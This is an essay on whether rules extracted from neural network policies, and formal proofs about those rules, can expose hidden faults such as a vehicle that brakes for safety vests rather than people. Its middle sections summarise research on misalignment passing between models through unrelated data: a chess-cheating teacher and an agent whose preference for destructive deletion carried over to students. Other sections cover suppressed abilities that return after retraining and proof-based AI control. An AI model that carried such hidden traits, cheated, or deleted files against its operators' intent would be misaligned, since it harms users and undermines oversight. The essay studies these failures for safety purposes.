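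The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a disagreement isn't necessarily a failure. Most are probably harmless, such as a slightly different path through an empty aisle. But fidelity counts all disagreements equally, so a fidelity score can't show that the remaining ones are harmless.

Butler and Finelli conclude that ordinary testing can't establish such low rates. They calculate that a single failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear, on average, with one copy of a system on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fidelity tests have two advantages over the tests Butler and Finelli considered. Nobody has to judge whether each answer is correct, since the network supplies the answer to match, and software can compare two policies much faster than either could drive a vehicle. The rule of three requires about 10¹⁵ comparisons without a mismatch, which would take 34 years on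 one machine running a million a second, or less than two weeks on a thousand such machines.

So for small networks, the number of comparisons may not be the main obstacle. The comparisons cover only states that the simulator produces, and if everyone in the simulator wears a vest, even 10¹⁵ comparisons will not include a visitor without one.

### When the more faithful policy does worse

Even if the engineers knew the fidelity exactly, on the right distribution, ranking two trees by fidelity could put them in the wrong order. Bastani and colleagues prove this in Theorem 2.3 of their VIPER paper, using an artificial task that amounts to walking along a corridor.

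Suppose the corridor has 99 squares on each side of the starting square. The 98th square on the left has a hatch, and going down it earns 300 points. Reaching the far right end earns between 299 and 300 points, and reaching the far left end earns nothing. The teacher walks left and goes down the hatch.

One copy of the teacher always moves left. It chooses the teacher's action on 99 of the 100 squares it visits, but it walks past the hatch on the 98th square and scores zero. Another copy always moves right. It agrees with the teacher on only 1 of the 100 squares it visits, yet it scores more than 299. In a longer corridor, the left-moving copy's fidelity gets even closer to 100%, and it still scores zero.

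Bastani and colleagues instead measure how much reward each chosen action gives up, which ranks the two copies correctly. VIPER itself uses a cruder weight, the loss from the worst available action, which doesn't help in this corridor. Trying to go down on a square without a hatch ends the run with nothing, so the worst action loses 300 points on nearly every square, and the square with the hatch gets no extra weight.

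A theorem about an artificial corridor shows that such a reversal can happen, but not how often. There is some evidence from trained policies, though. Bewley describes earlier experiments with trees copied from car-driving policies, in which medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes as the largest ones, although the largest matched the policies on over 99.9% of an unseen test set. Bewley also cites a tree fitted to a network that plays a Mario game. The tree's score levelled off about 30% below the network's, and doubling the tree's size did not improve it.

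If a wrong goal changes the vehicle's behavior only around visitors, the visitor is like the hatch. The tree can match the network everywhere else and still differ from it around visitors, where the match matters most. A tree with mediocre fidelity, on the other hand, might reproduce the fault perfectly and differ only in how it steers through empty aisles.

### Agreement on unfamiliar inputs

Engineers who use a tree to explain a network hope it will predict the network's behaviour in situations they haven't tested. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested a similar hope in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They simplified the internals of networks rather than fitting trees, but they used a similar measure, which was how often the simplified and original models make the same prediction.

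The main experiment used small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained on 200,000 strings of brackets such as ([]){}. The strings had 20 kinds of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. To close a bracket correctly, the network has to find the matching opening bracket, which in the test was at least 10 positions back. The original networks did this perfectly on familiar patterns of opening and closing and almost perfectly on new patterns. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, their accuracy was about 75%.

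Friedman and colleagues then simplified the layer that looks back for the matching bracket by compressing its internal representations, using a sample of 1,000 training strings to choose which directions to keep. With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time on familiar patterns. On new patterns, its predictions differed considerably from the original's, which were almost all correct. A version with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original still worked. Engineers who trusted the simplified models would have expected failures that the original networks didn't have.

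Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues forced the layer to attend only to the bracket it scored highest. This version was faithful to the original on both familiar and new patterns, but slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting. That error is more dangerous for a safety check, because the simplified version gets cases right that the network gets wrong. The result also shows that passing one test on unfamiliar inputs doesn't guarantee passing another.

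The gap also appeared in larger networks that predict the next character of computer code. When the networks were trained on Java, simplified versions matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was words that had appeared earlier in the code, where simplifying a single component cut agreement to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. But Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, perhaps because the surrounding text in human-written code gives other clues to the right bracket.

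Friedman and colleagues think the simplified models keep features that are strong in the training data, such as whether a bracket's depth is odd or even, and lose finer ones that matter on other data. They suggest that using unfamiliar data in the simplification might narrow the gap, though weakly represented features could still be lost. None of their networks controlled anything, and decision trees may diverge from networks in other ways. A tree gives the same answer however far an input goes beyond its last threshold, while a network's output can keep changing, so there is little reason to expect trees to do better than the simplified models.

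### Looking for rare inputs on purpose

Engineers can use importance sampling, which draws states from a distribution where rare cases are common and then weights the results to correct for this. For example, they might put a visitor without a vest in 1 state in 10 instead of 1 in 100,000, and count each of those states about 1/10,000 as much as a normal one in the fidelity estimate. A test of 20,000 states would then include about 2,000 visitors, so it would almost certainly reveal a disagreement about them. But engineers can only set this up if they already suspect that vests matter.

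Li and colleagues derive an exact formula for how much worse a tree does than its network. The formula weights each of the network's recorded states by how much more often the tree would visit it than the network does. They then drop the weight, reasoning that the difference becomes negligible with unlimited data and a tree of unlimited size. For small trees, they add a penalty for disagreement instead. Even with the weight, a state that the network never visited contributes nothing, because there is no record of it to weight.

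Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN partly solves this, even if nobody suspects that the network relies on vests. Before it finishes a branch, it generates inputs that satisfy the branch's conditions and runs the network on them. It draws each remaining reading separately, according to how often each value occurs in the data. Suppose 10% of warehouse states contain a person and the same 10% contain a vest. In the branch for "person ahead", nine in ten of the generated inputs will have no vest. The network would drive on for those and brake for the rest, so TREPAN would detect that the branch isn't finished.

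This works because it breaks the correlation between the readings, but it also breaks useful correlations. Many made-up inputs will therefore be physically impossible, and the tree may use up branches on how the network responds to them. TREPAN also works first on the parts of the tree that many inputs reach and where fidelity is low, so it may leave parts that few inputs reach until later, and trees in the original experiments were limited to 15 questions. The method needs the vest to be a separate reading, because it can't shuffle a feature that appears only within a camera image.

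Adaptive stress testing searches through whole sequences of events. A second learning algorithm controls the simulated surroundings, such as where people walk and how noisy the sensors are, and earns a reward for causing a failure through reasonably likely events. It can find failures that require several unlucky events in a row, which random sampling would almost never produce. It needs a simulator that can produce a visitor and a definition of failure that covers visitors. Engineers could avoid defining failure by giving the reward for any disagreement between the tree and the network, but the search would then miss any fault they share.

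A solver can search all possible inputs without sampling. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts fidelity on a finite set of points with agreement on every input in the domain, and notes options in between, such as checking one region. Checking the full domain can take a lot of computation. Even deciding whether a single tree is equivalent to a given collection of trees is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

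Solvers can also look for states where the tree breaks a stated requirement. Bastani and colleagues tested a 31-node tree that had played a simplified version of Pong perfectly. The solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault, so the extraction had introduced it, and the tree's perfect score had not revealed it. The researchers added one node to the tree by hand, ran the solver again and proved that the repaired tree never loses. This required exact equations for the ball's motion, which they didn't have for the Atari version of the game.

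Counterexample-guided re-extraction automates the repair. Each time the solver finds a bad state, the algorithm adds it to the training data with the correct action and refits the tree. If extraction introduced the fault, as in Pong, the network can supply the correct action. But when the fault is in the network itself, as with the visitor in the dark jacket, the network outputs "drive on", and refitting the tree to that output would only make it reproduce the mistake more closely. Someone who knows that the vehicle should stop for visitors has to provide the label.

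## Whether misbehaviour passes from the network into the rules

The tree learns to imitate what the network does in the states that engineers record, so it tends to copy misbehaviour that appears in the record and omit misbehaviour that nothing triggered. If the record shows the warehouse network driving past a visitor, the tree can learn to do the same. If the record has no visitors, the tree responds to one with the action at whichever leaf the visitor's readings lead to, regardless of what the network would have done.

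The rules can leave out drastic misbehaviour. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model whose accuracy on questions with one label rose from 40% to 63% during training, while its accuracy on identical questions with another label fell from 40% to zero. Rules fitted only to its answers under the first label would describe a fairly competent model.

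A record can also contain evidence of a fault without showing the fault itself. Suppose the warehouse network brakes slightly late whenever a pallet hides part of a worker's vest. Nobody gets hurt, but a decision tree that tests the vest reading fits the record better than one that tests the person's outline. A vehicle controlled by the first tree will drive past visitors who aren't wearing vests, even though the record contains no visitors.

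It would be more worrying if a fault could pass into the rules without any such evidence. Researchers have seen something like this happen between neural networks, mostly language models, but their experiments did not test decision trees. None of the studies discussed here extracts rules from a reinforcement-learning policy with a known, planted defect, though someone may have done it. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents would be good subjects because their wrong goal is known. Researchers could fit one tree to runs with the coin in its usual place and another to runs with the coin elsewhere, then compare the two trees. Without such results, any conclusion about trees depends on why faults pass between networks and whether a tree has the parts this requires.

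### What the data leaves open

Researchers call it distillation when they train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) gives a theorem about a very simple kind of student, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If the student starts with weights w₀ and the teacher has weights w*, training ends at

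w = w₀ + P(w* − w₀),

where P keeps only the part of the difference that the training data can reveal. In every other respect, the student stays as it started.

Suppose the warehouse network had only two weights, one for the vest reading and one for the outline. A score of 1 means brake and 0 means drive on. The teacher's weights are (1, 0), so it brakes only for vests. In training, the two readings are always equal, so the data determine only the sum of the weights. Three students with different starting weights end up as follows.

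| Starting weights (vest, outline) | Final weights | Score for a visitor without a vest |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1) | 1 |

All three students match the teacher perfectly in training, but only the first copies its fault. A teacher that started at (0.5, −0.5) and learned to brake from the same kind of data would end at exactly (1, 0). So the first student inherits the fault because it shares the teacher's starting point, or initialisation, and training on the data takes it along the same path.

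### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud and colleagues found a stranger version of this in language models and named it subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) describes the main experiment. The researchers prompted a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, to favour a certain animal or tree, had it generate only numbers, and trained a student model on them. The student then named the teacher's favourite over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher produced harmful answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model.

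Cloud and colleagues also proved that, assuming a single small training step, a student that starts close enough to its teacher will acquire the teacher's trait (as summarised by Kitkana and Arora, 2026, in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*).

Let Δ be the difference between the teacher's weights and the starting weights it shares with the student, and let J be a table of how much each output on the unrelated data changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step of size η that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The dot product of this change with Δ is η‖JΔ‖², which cannot be negative. So if the student learns to match the teacher on any data where their outputs differ, its first step moves its weights towards the teacher's. *Why Ghost Outputs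 Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that in an idealised case the same step also improves the student at the teacher's original task.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the theorem doesn't guarantee later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the start. Kitkana and Arora tested this with small networks that classify handwritten digits. They trained the student only to match the teacher's three extra outputs, which were unrelated to classification, on images of random noise. The student still classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The overlap between the two directions was tiny and positive in only 78% of steps. But when the researchers removed the overlapping part from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

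This mechanism needs a shared initialisation and weights that affect many situations at once, and decision trees have neither. CART, the usual fitting algorithm, starts with no questions or weights, so a tree has no initialisation to share with the network. VIPER even builds a new tree in every round. A network weight adjusted for empty aisles may also affect braking, whereas each leaf's action in a tree depends on the recorded states that reach that leaf. States from elsewhere can influence which questions the tree contains, but they can't change its actions around visitors by adjusting a shared weight.

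This holds for trees fitted by imitation, but not for exact conversion, which rewrites the network's own weights.

### Is a shared start necessary?

Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the two must share the internal structures that connect a trait with odd patterns in the output. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, trace the effect mainly to a single direction in the model's internal activity. Such directions are partly specific to each model. For example, adding an OLMo model's direction to its own activity made it worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

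Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) show in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that a trait can pass from teacher to student without a shared start. They trained thousands of small language models on numbers generated by teachers with a favourite animal. In every condition, the number of students that favoured the animal more strongly than any control student did was far above chance. The effect was much weaker when teacher and student had less in common.

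| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initialisation, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initialisation, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initialisation and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

The frequency of each number explains part of the transfer. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, students of one model family still acquired 40% to 92% of the preference. A tree can also copy how often each action occurs, but it outputs only actions, so these frequencies can't affect another kind of output, such as a favourite animal.

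Another of their experiments is closer to VIPER, in which the tree chooses where to go and the network labels the states it reaches. Here the student wrote the text and the teacher gave a probability for every possible next word. Preferences passed to the student, and sharing a model with the teacher gave no consistent advantage. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment also passes this way. These results are less worrying for VIPER because its labels carry less information. Its tree receives only the action the network prefers, while the language student received probabilities for all words, including the names of animals. Transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues left those names out of the comparison.

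The effect can be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it often disappeared when the test prompt differed from the training prompt. It also disappeared when they retrained all the student's weights instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues observed it under full retraining.

A student can pick up more than a favourite animal from its teacher. In Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Owls*, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that cheats at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Planted behaviour that appears only on a cue sometimes passes to a neural student, but not always.

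### An agent that learned to delete

The closest experiment to policy extraction is in Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, which studies language-model agents that choose actions such as archiving or deleting a file. The researchers trained a teacher agent to prefer deletion, then made 400 records of it working on tasks that gave no reason to delete anything. They discarded every record that mentioned a destructive action, trained a student agent on the rest, and gave the student ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file.

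The student chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. A control student, whose teacher had learned the same tasks with reversible actions, chose a destructive action first in 6.9%, so part of the increase came from the format of the training data. The 35.5% figure is an average of three training runs that varied widely (59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%). With a student from another model family, the rate rose by an average of only 9.3 percentage points, and in one of the three runs it fell below that model's starting rate.

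The actions left in the biased teacher's records were milder than those in the control teacher's, so a student that copied only the visible choices should have become more cautious. A decision tree can copy only visible choices, so one fitted to records like these would probably have behaved better than the teacher, and engineers who used it to judge the teacher would have misjudged it.

Dang and colleagues couldn't identify what carried the preference. It may have been the filter, since the tasks left after filtering may form a pattern. Filtering has a simpler effect on trees, because if the warehouse company deletes near misses from the record before extraction, it removes the states from which a tree could have learned the fault.

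### Abilities that stay in the old weights

A network can also have abilities that it no longer shows. Developers sometimes try to remove a dangerous ability by further training (unlearning), but a little retraining often brings it back. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show that a network's outputs can't reliably reveal whether an ability is gone. They trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both on Korean again, the bilingual model recovered the language quickly. A model that started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

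The same thing happened with ordinary unlearning methods. In an arithmetic test, one method left a model with 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division, the unwanted skills. Distilling that model into a randomly initialised student made the unwanted skills take much longer to come back. Distillation helped less with a method that had left 6.8% accuracy on those skills, so the student's resistance seems to depend on how well they were suppressed in the teacher.

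Lee and colleagues then varied how much of the old network the student kept by mixing random noise into the old weights before distillation. With more noise, the student resisted relearning better but needed more computation to recover its useful skills. At the strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation.

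A decision tree extracted from a network keeps none of the network's weights. Suppose the company notices the vest problem and trains the network further until it brakes for visitors in the simulator. The network may still contain hidden traces of the old behaviour, and if its training continues on data without visitors, it could return to braking for vests fairly quickly. A tree extracted from the corrected network can copy the new behaviour without those traces.

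The comparison is limited, though, because Lee and colleagues' student had examples of how its teacher responded to Korean, whereas a tree fitted to a record without visitors has no examples involving them. The tree must also still output "brake" or "drive on" when a visitor appears, while a language model that hasn't learned Korean just writes bad Korean.

### A clean tree as evidence

Suppose the engineers think there is a 20% chance that the network brakes for vests and not for people. They extract a tree, and it brakes for human outlines. How much this should reassure them depends on m, the probability that the record contains no visitors.

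If a single recorded visitor is enough for the tree to copy the network's rule, and the tree otherwise picks the vest or the outline with equal chance, a sound network produces a clean tree with probability 1 − m/2 and a faulty network does so with probability m/2. A clean tree therefore multiplies the odds that the network is sound by (2 − m)/m.

If m is 95%, as in the earlier example where visitors stay in view for 20 states, the factor is about 1.1, and the engineers' 20% should fall only to about 18%. It should fall to about 5% if m is 37%, and to roughly 0.1% if m is 1%. A clean tree is strong evidence only when the record almost certainly includes the situation, and in that case the engineers could look at what the network did there.

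By the same calculation, a tree that brakes for vests is equally weak evidence that the network does. But it is more useful than a clean tree, because somebody who sees the vest branch may think to test the network on a made-up state with an outline and no vest. With a clean tree, the engineers would need another reason to run that test, such as a training record showing that everyone in the simulator wore a vest.

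If the tree drives the vehicle, the network's fault no longer matters to the visitor. The engineers still have to check the tree, since its use of the outline may be due to chance, but they can do so directly, without knowing what the network would have done. If the network drives, the clean tree gives them a readable description of a vehicle that stops for everyone, but it lowers their estimate of the risk by less than two percentage points in the 95% case.

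## What a proof about the rules establishes

A random sample can easily miss a visitor who appears in 1 state in 100,000. A proof covers every state the equations allow, however rare, so it could catch faults that fidelity tests miss. The faults it catches depend on what engineers give the solver: the rules, a description of how the world responds to them, and a specification.

### A tree that never loses at Pong

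Bastani and colleagues proved that a 31-node tree never loses at a simplified version of Pong with no opponent. A ball bounces off the top and sides of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and a paddle at the bottom has to return it. Five numbers describe the state: the ball's horizontal and vertical positions and speeds, and the paddle's position. The tree moves the paddle left or right, or leaves it where it is. The game ends if the ball reaches the bottom 4 or more units from the paddle's centre.

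This game suits a solver because it is piecewise linear. The ball moves in a straight line between bounces, and each bounce only reverses one component of its velocity. The tree divides the states by thresholds and takes a fixed action in each region. The states therefore split into a finite number of regions, and within each, the next state is a linear function of the current one.

A game can go on forever, and a solver can't check infinitely many steps. Bastani and colleagues therefore proved that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. This is an invariant, a statement that remains true however long the game lasts. The limit is 40 because the ball moves at least 1 unit vertically per step and a full trip down and up is 40 units. Each return starts the argument again, so checking 40 steps is enough for a game of any length.

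In simplified form, let D₀ mean that the ball starts in the upper half and is falling, Mₜ that step t follows the laws of motion and the tree's choice of action, and Rₜ that the ball is rising at step t. The claim to prove is

(D₀ and M₁ and … and M₄₀) implies (R₁ or … or R₄₀).

The solver looks for numbers that make the claim false. If there are none, the tree never loses. If it finds some, they describe a game that the tree loses.

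It did find some, for a ball that starts near the edge of the screen, although the tree had played perfectly in tests. The researchers fixed this in two ways, either by adding the extra node to the tree or by leaving the tree unchanged and lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either fix, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

The longer paddle is a legitimate fix, but it changes the environment and leaves the tree's odd behaviour in place. Similarly, if a solver found the visitor in the dark jacket, the warehouse company could require all visitors to wear a vest. Once that requirement was in the model, the solver would prove that the vehicle stops for everyone, but the vehicle would still drive past anyone who forgot their vest.

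Bastani and colleagues also checked whether a cart-pole tree was stable, meaning that the pole settles upright. Neither the tree nor the network was stable. The tree still had a perfect score because the reward required only that the pole stay above a certain height. To get a stable tree, they had to use a conventional controller as the teacher instead of the network.

Without equations of motion for the Atari version of Pong, the proof could cover only robustness, which is how far the readings can shift before the tree changes its action. This took under 3 seconds per state. A verification tool for neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of the same five states and timed out after an hour on the other. Proving robustness does little to reveal a wrong goal, because a tree that drives past the visitor can keep doing so when its readings shift.

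### Eighteen properties of a drone team

Farooq and Iqbal, in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, attempted a much larger problem. Their drones capture three targets on a 20-by-20 grid and send each other coded messages. The main experiments used five drones, whose networks completed the task in 73.8% of episodes.

Trees fitted to the drones' 14 raw readings matched the networks on only 78.2% of held-out states. When Farooq and Iqbal let the fitting algorithm choose from 50 features, such as the distance to the nearest target and the number of drones in range, agreement rose to 97.9%. These trees have about 1,800 questions each.

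The researchers then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in systems that involve chance. In this model, chance comes from the drones' random starting positions and a simulated error rate. At each leaf, a drone takes the leaf's action with a probability based on how often the network did so in held-out data, 94% on average, and otherwise acts at random. PRISM therefore analysed a noisy version of the trees, but the noise made little difference to the collision probability, which is 0.3% with it and 0.25% without it.

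A complete model of all five drones would have been too large, so Farooq and Iqbal calculated a collision probability for each pair and added the results. In each calculation, they replaced the other drones with random processes fitted to 1,000 recorded episodes. The analysis took 52 minutes. For comparison, they ran the original networks through 10,000 simulated episodes.

| Property | Requirement | Trees (PRISM) | Networks (simulation) |
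|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | At most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Crossing the boundary | At most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Safe separation throughout | At least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| At least one target captured | At least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| All targets captured in 200 steps | At least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

Sixteen of the 18 properties held, including all five about safety. The other two failed because the trees captured all the targets too rarely and divided up roles less well than required.

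### From the trees to the networks

Farooq and Iqbal say that they verified an approximation and not the networks themselves. They do give a formula for carrying a result across:

p_network ≤ p_tree + H × ε,

where each p is the probability of something bad, such as a collision, H is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the rate of disagreement. To see why it holds, start the tree and the network in the same state and give them the same luck. Until they first disagree, they do exactly the same things. The network can therefore have a collision that the tree avoids only if the run contains a disagreement. The chance of at least one disagreement is no more than the sum of the chances at each step, which is H × ε.

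With a fidelity of 97.9%, ε is 0.021. An episode has 200 steps, so H × ε is 4.2, and the formula gives an upper bound of 4.203 on the collision probability. Since no probability exceeds 1, this rules out nothing, and Farooq and Iqbal call the bound vacuous. The bound is arguably also too low, because all five drones act at every step and a disagreement by any of them can change what happens.

The formula is useful only at much higher fidelity. The trees' 0.3% is 0.7 percentage points below the 1% collision limit, so ε could be at most 0.000035, a fidelity of 99.9965%. By the rule of three, engineers would need about 86,000 independent test states with no disagreements to establish that.

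Multiplying the per-step chances still gives a weak result. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses (1 − ε)ⁿ for the chance that a model with an error probability of ε per step stays correct for n steps. For the drones this is 0.979²⁰⁰, or about 1.4%, so almost every episode could contain a disagreement.

The case for the networks therefore rests on the simulations, supported by an analysis of where the trees and networks disagree. About 68% of disagreements are in crowded areas, where a drone has at least three others in range, and only 7% are within two squares of another drone. Farooq and Iqbal think this explains why the collision figures match so closely while the capture figures differ more. That is plausible, but the 7% is a share of disagreements, so it doesn't show how often the trees match the networks when drones are close together. Those close-range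 disagreements make up about 0.15% of all states. If drones are within two squares of each other in only 1% of states, the trees and networks disagree in about 15% of those.

One of the paper's worst-case calculations is wrong. Farooq and Iqbal put the error in each pair's collision probability at no more than 0.08 percentage points. Seven drones form 21 pairs, so the total error could be 1.68 points. They say this leaves the result "well below the 1% safety threshold", but the error alone exceeds that threshold, and adding the calculated collision probability of 0.41% brings the total to 2.09%. Even with five drones, the ten pairs could add 0.8 points of error to the 0.3% collision probability, for a total of 1.1%.

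The real error is probably much smaller. The 0.08 figure seems to come from a test in which the probability for the whole team changed by that amount, so multiplying it by 21 exaggerates the error. Simulations of seven drones gave a collision rate of 0.38%, close to the calculated rate. The conclusion may well be right given these simulations, but the worst-case argument doesn't support it.

All these results assume that the drones start at random positions, as they did in training. Farooq and Iqbal warn that the results don't cover drones that start in a cluster, near the boundary or in positions chosen by an adversary. PRISM could analyse other starting positions without new trees, but testing the networks from those positions would require new simulations. The original analysis and simulations would both miss a wrong goal that affects behaviour only from unusual starting positions.

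### The rules and the network

A product can be unsafe despite a valid proof if there is a gap between the rules and the network, between the model and the world, between the specification and the intention, or between the mathematics and the processor's arithmetic. Closing one of these gaps does nothing to close the others.

The drone trees behaved much like their networks, but Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, found a case where the rules were safe but the network wasn't. They trained policies built from logical formulas to imitate networks on 26 planning tasks, such as driving a truck along an icy route. Their verifier, limited to 24 hours per task, finished on only 5 of the networks, compared with 12 of the formula policies trained on the networks' chosen actions and 16 of those trained on the networks'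 scores for every action.

Most of these formula policies were unsafe. This was a reasonable sign that the networks were unsafe too, since sampling found unsafe runs for 18 of the 21 networks on which the verifier had run out of time. On one transport task, however, the verifier proved a formula policy safe although the network it imitated is unsafe. Letting the formulas drive the truck removes the fault, but if the network still drives it, the proof hides the fault.

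Learning the scores produced four policies that the verifier could prove safe, instead of one. Putrich and colleagues suggest that the scores help because they show how bad an unsafe action is. But these policies reached their goals less often, and on some tasks much less often.

Engineers can avoid a mismatch between the rules and the deployed system by running the rules instead of the network, or by converting the network into rules that match it on every input. The rest of the safety argument still depends on the model, the specification and the processor.

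### The model and the world

The Pong proof is complete because its equations describe the game exactly, which is possible for few real systems. Bastani and colleagues' proof that a decision tree keeps the pole up in cart-pole covered ten time steps, while a perfect test run lasted 200. The proof also used a linear approximation that works only while the pole is nearly upright.

Suppose the warehouse model assumes that braking slows the vehicle by 2 metres per second each second. The vehicle can then stop from 2 metres per second within 1 metre, so a decision tree that brakes 1.5 metres from a person passes verification. If a wet floor halves the braking, the vehicle needs 2 metres and hits the person, even though the proof is still valid for the dry floor in the model.

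A model can also hide the vest problem. If whoever wrote the model followed the site rules and assumed that everyone wears a vest, the solver will prove "brakes for every person" about a tree that tests only for vests. The specification is right, but the model describes people incorrectly.

### The specification and the intention

Suppose the model includes people without vests, but an engineer writes the specification as "whenever there is a vest within 3 metres, brake". The solver will quickly prove that the tree that copied the network's fault meets this specification. The vehicle will brake for every vest within 3 metres, as proved, but it will still drive past the visitor in the dark jacket.

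The same specification would reject a better tree. If a tree brakes for human outlines, the solver will produce a counterexample in which the vehicle drives past a vest on a coat hook. An engineer might treat this as a bug, add the state to the data with the label "brake" and refit the tree. That one state would be enough to make CART pick the vest question, so the fix prompted by verification would leave a vehicle that no longer stops for visitors without vests.

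The designers care about people, and a vest is a measurable proxy for a person. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy may match people's judgement in normal situations but diverge from it once a system optimises for the proxy. Specifying outcomes is often better than specifying readings and actions, and "the moving vehicle never touches a person" would catch the fault here. But the solver can check this only with a model of what happens after each action, so the result depends more on the model.

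Dalrymple and colleagues also rank specifications on a scale from 0, meaning no specification, to 7, meaning one that encodes everything people might want in every context. The warehouse requirement would be at level 3, a hand-written specification of a limited property. That is often enough for a single machine with a narrow job, but it covers only the dangers its writers thought to include.

### The mathematics and the arithmetic

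Solvers can use exact arithmetic, while processors usually round numbers. In the standard 64-bit format, 0.1 plus 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3. Suppose a decision tree makes a vehicle brake when the sum of two readings is at most 0.3. If the readings are 0.1 and 0.2, the vehicle brakes according to the proof, but the real vehicle drives on because its processor computes a sum above 0.3.

Farooq and Iqbal avoid rounding in their model by using only whole numbers. Their drones occupy grid squares, so squared distances are always whole numbers, and "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12". The proof applies to the running program only if the program uses the same test. The compiler that translates the rules into machine instructions must also preserve their meaning, and the hardware must execute those instructions correctly. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers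 have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

### The case for building safety on proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only guaranteed way to control AI systems more capable than people, because no system can do what is provably impossible. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check, and one checker the paper cites is only 300 lines long. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI system they don't trust.

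Tegmark and Omohundro's plan resembles policy extraction. Neural networks would do the learning, and AI would then turn what they had learned into ordinary code with a proof attached. Since the code would run in place of the network, there would be no gap between rules and network. They divide the work into discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, generating the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They want people to stay in charge of the specification, with help from AI.

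They also argue that in any finite system, a safety property without a proof must have a violation, which a capable AI might find and exploit. This is a good reason to want proofs of the properties people have written down, but those proofs don't help with the visitor if nobody has written a property about visitors.

In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small success with this plan. Software extracted a Python program from a network that had learned to add, and researchers proved that the program correctly adds any numbers, including those outside the training set. The proof could cover rare inputs because everyone agrees on what correct addition is. Driving safely around people has no comparable definition.

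*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this kind of extraction as a research priority, but describes it as also reducing what the AI system can do. Its example is a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but couldn't write down how to recognise their own mother. By the same reasoning, the warehouse vehicle's braking logic could probably become verified code, while the detector that produces the outline reading might have to remain a neural network.

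Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, propose a broader framework called guaranteed safe AI, which combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier can produce a full proof or a weaker result, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm, and every guarantee is relative to the world model.

### Objections and replies

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the gap between model and world is too wide for formal verification to work against major AI threats in the near future. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults. The proof didn't cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the total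 failure risk of Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk.

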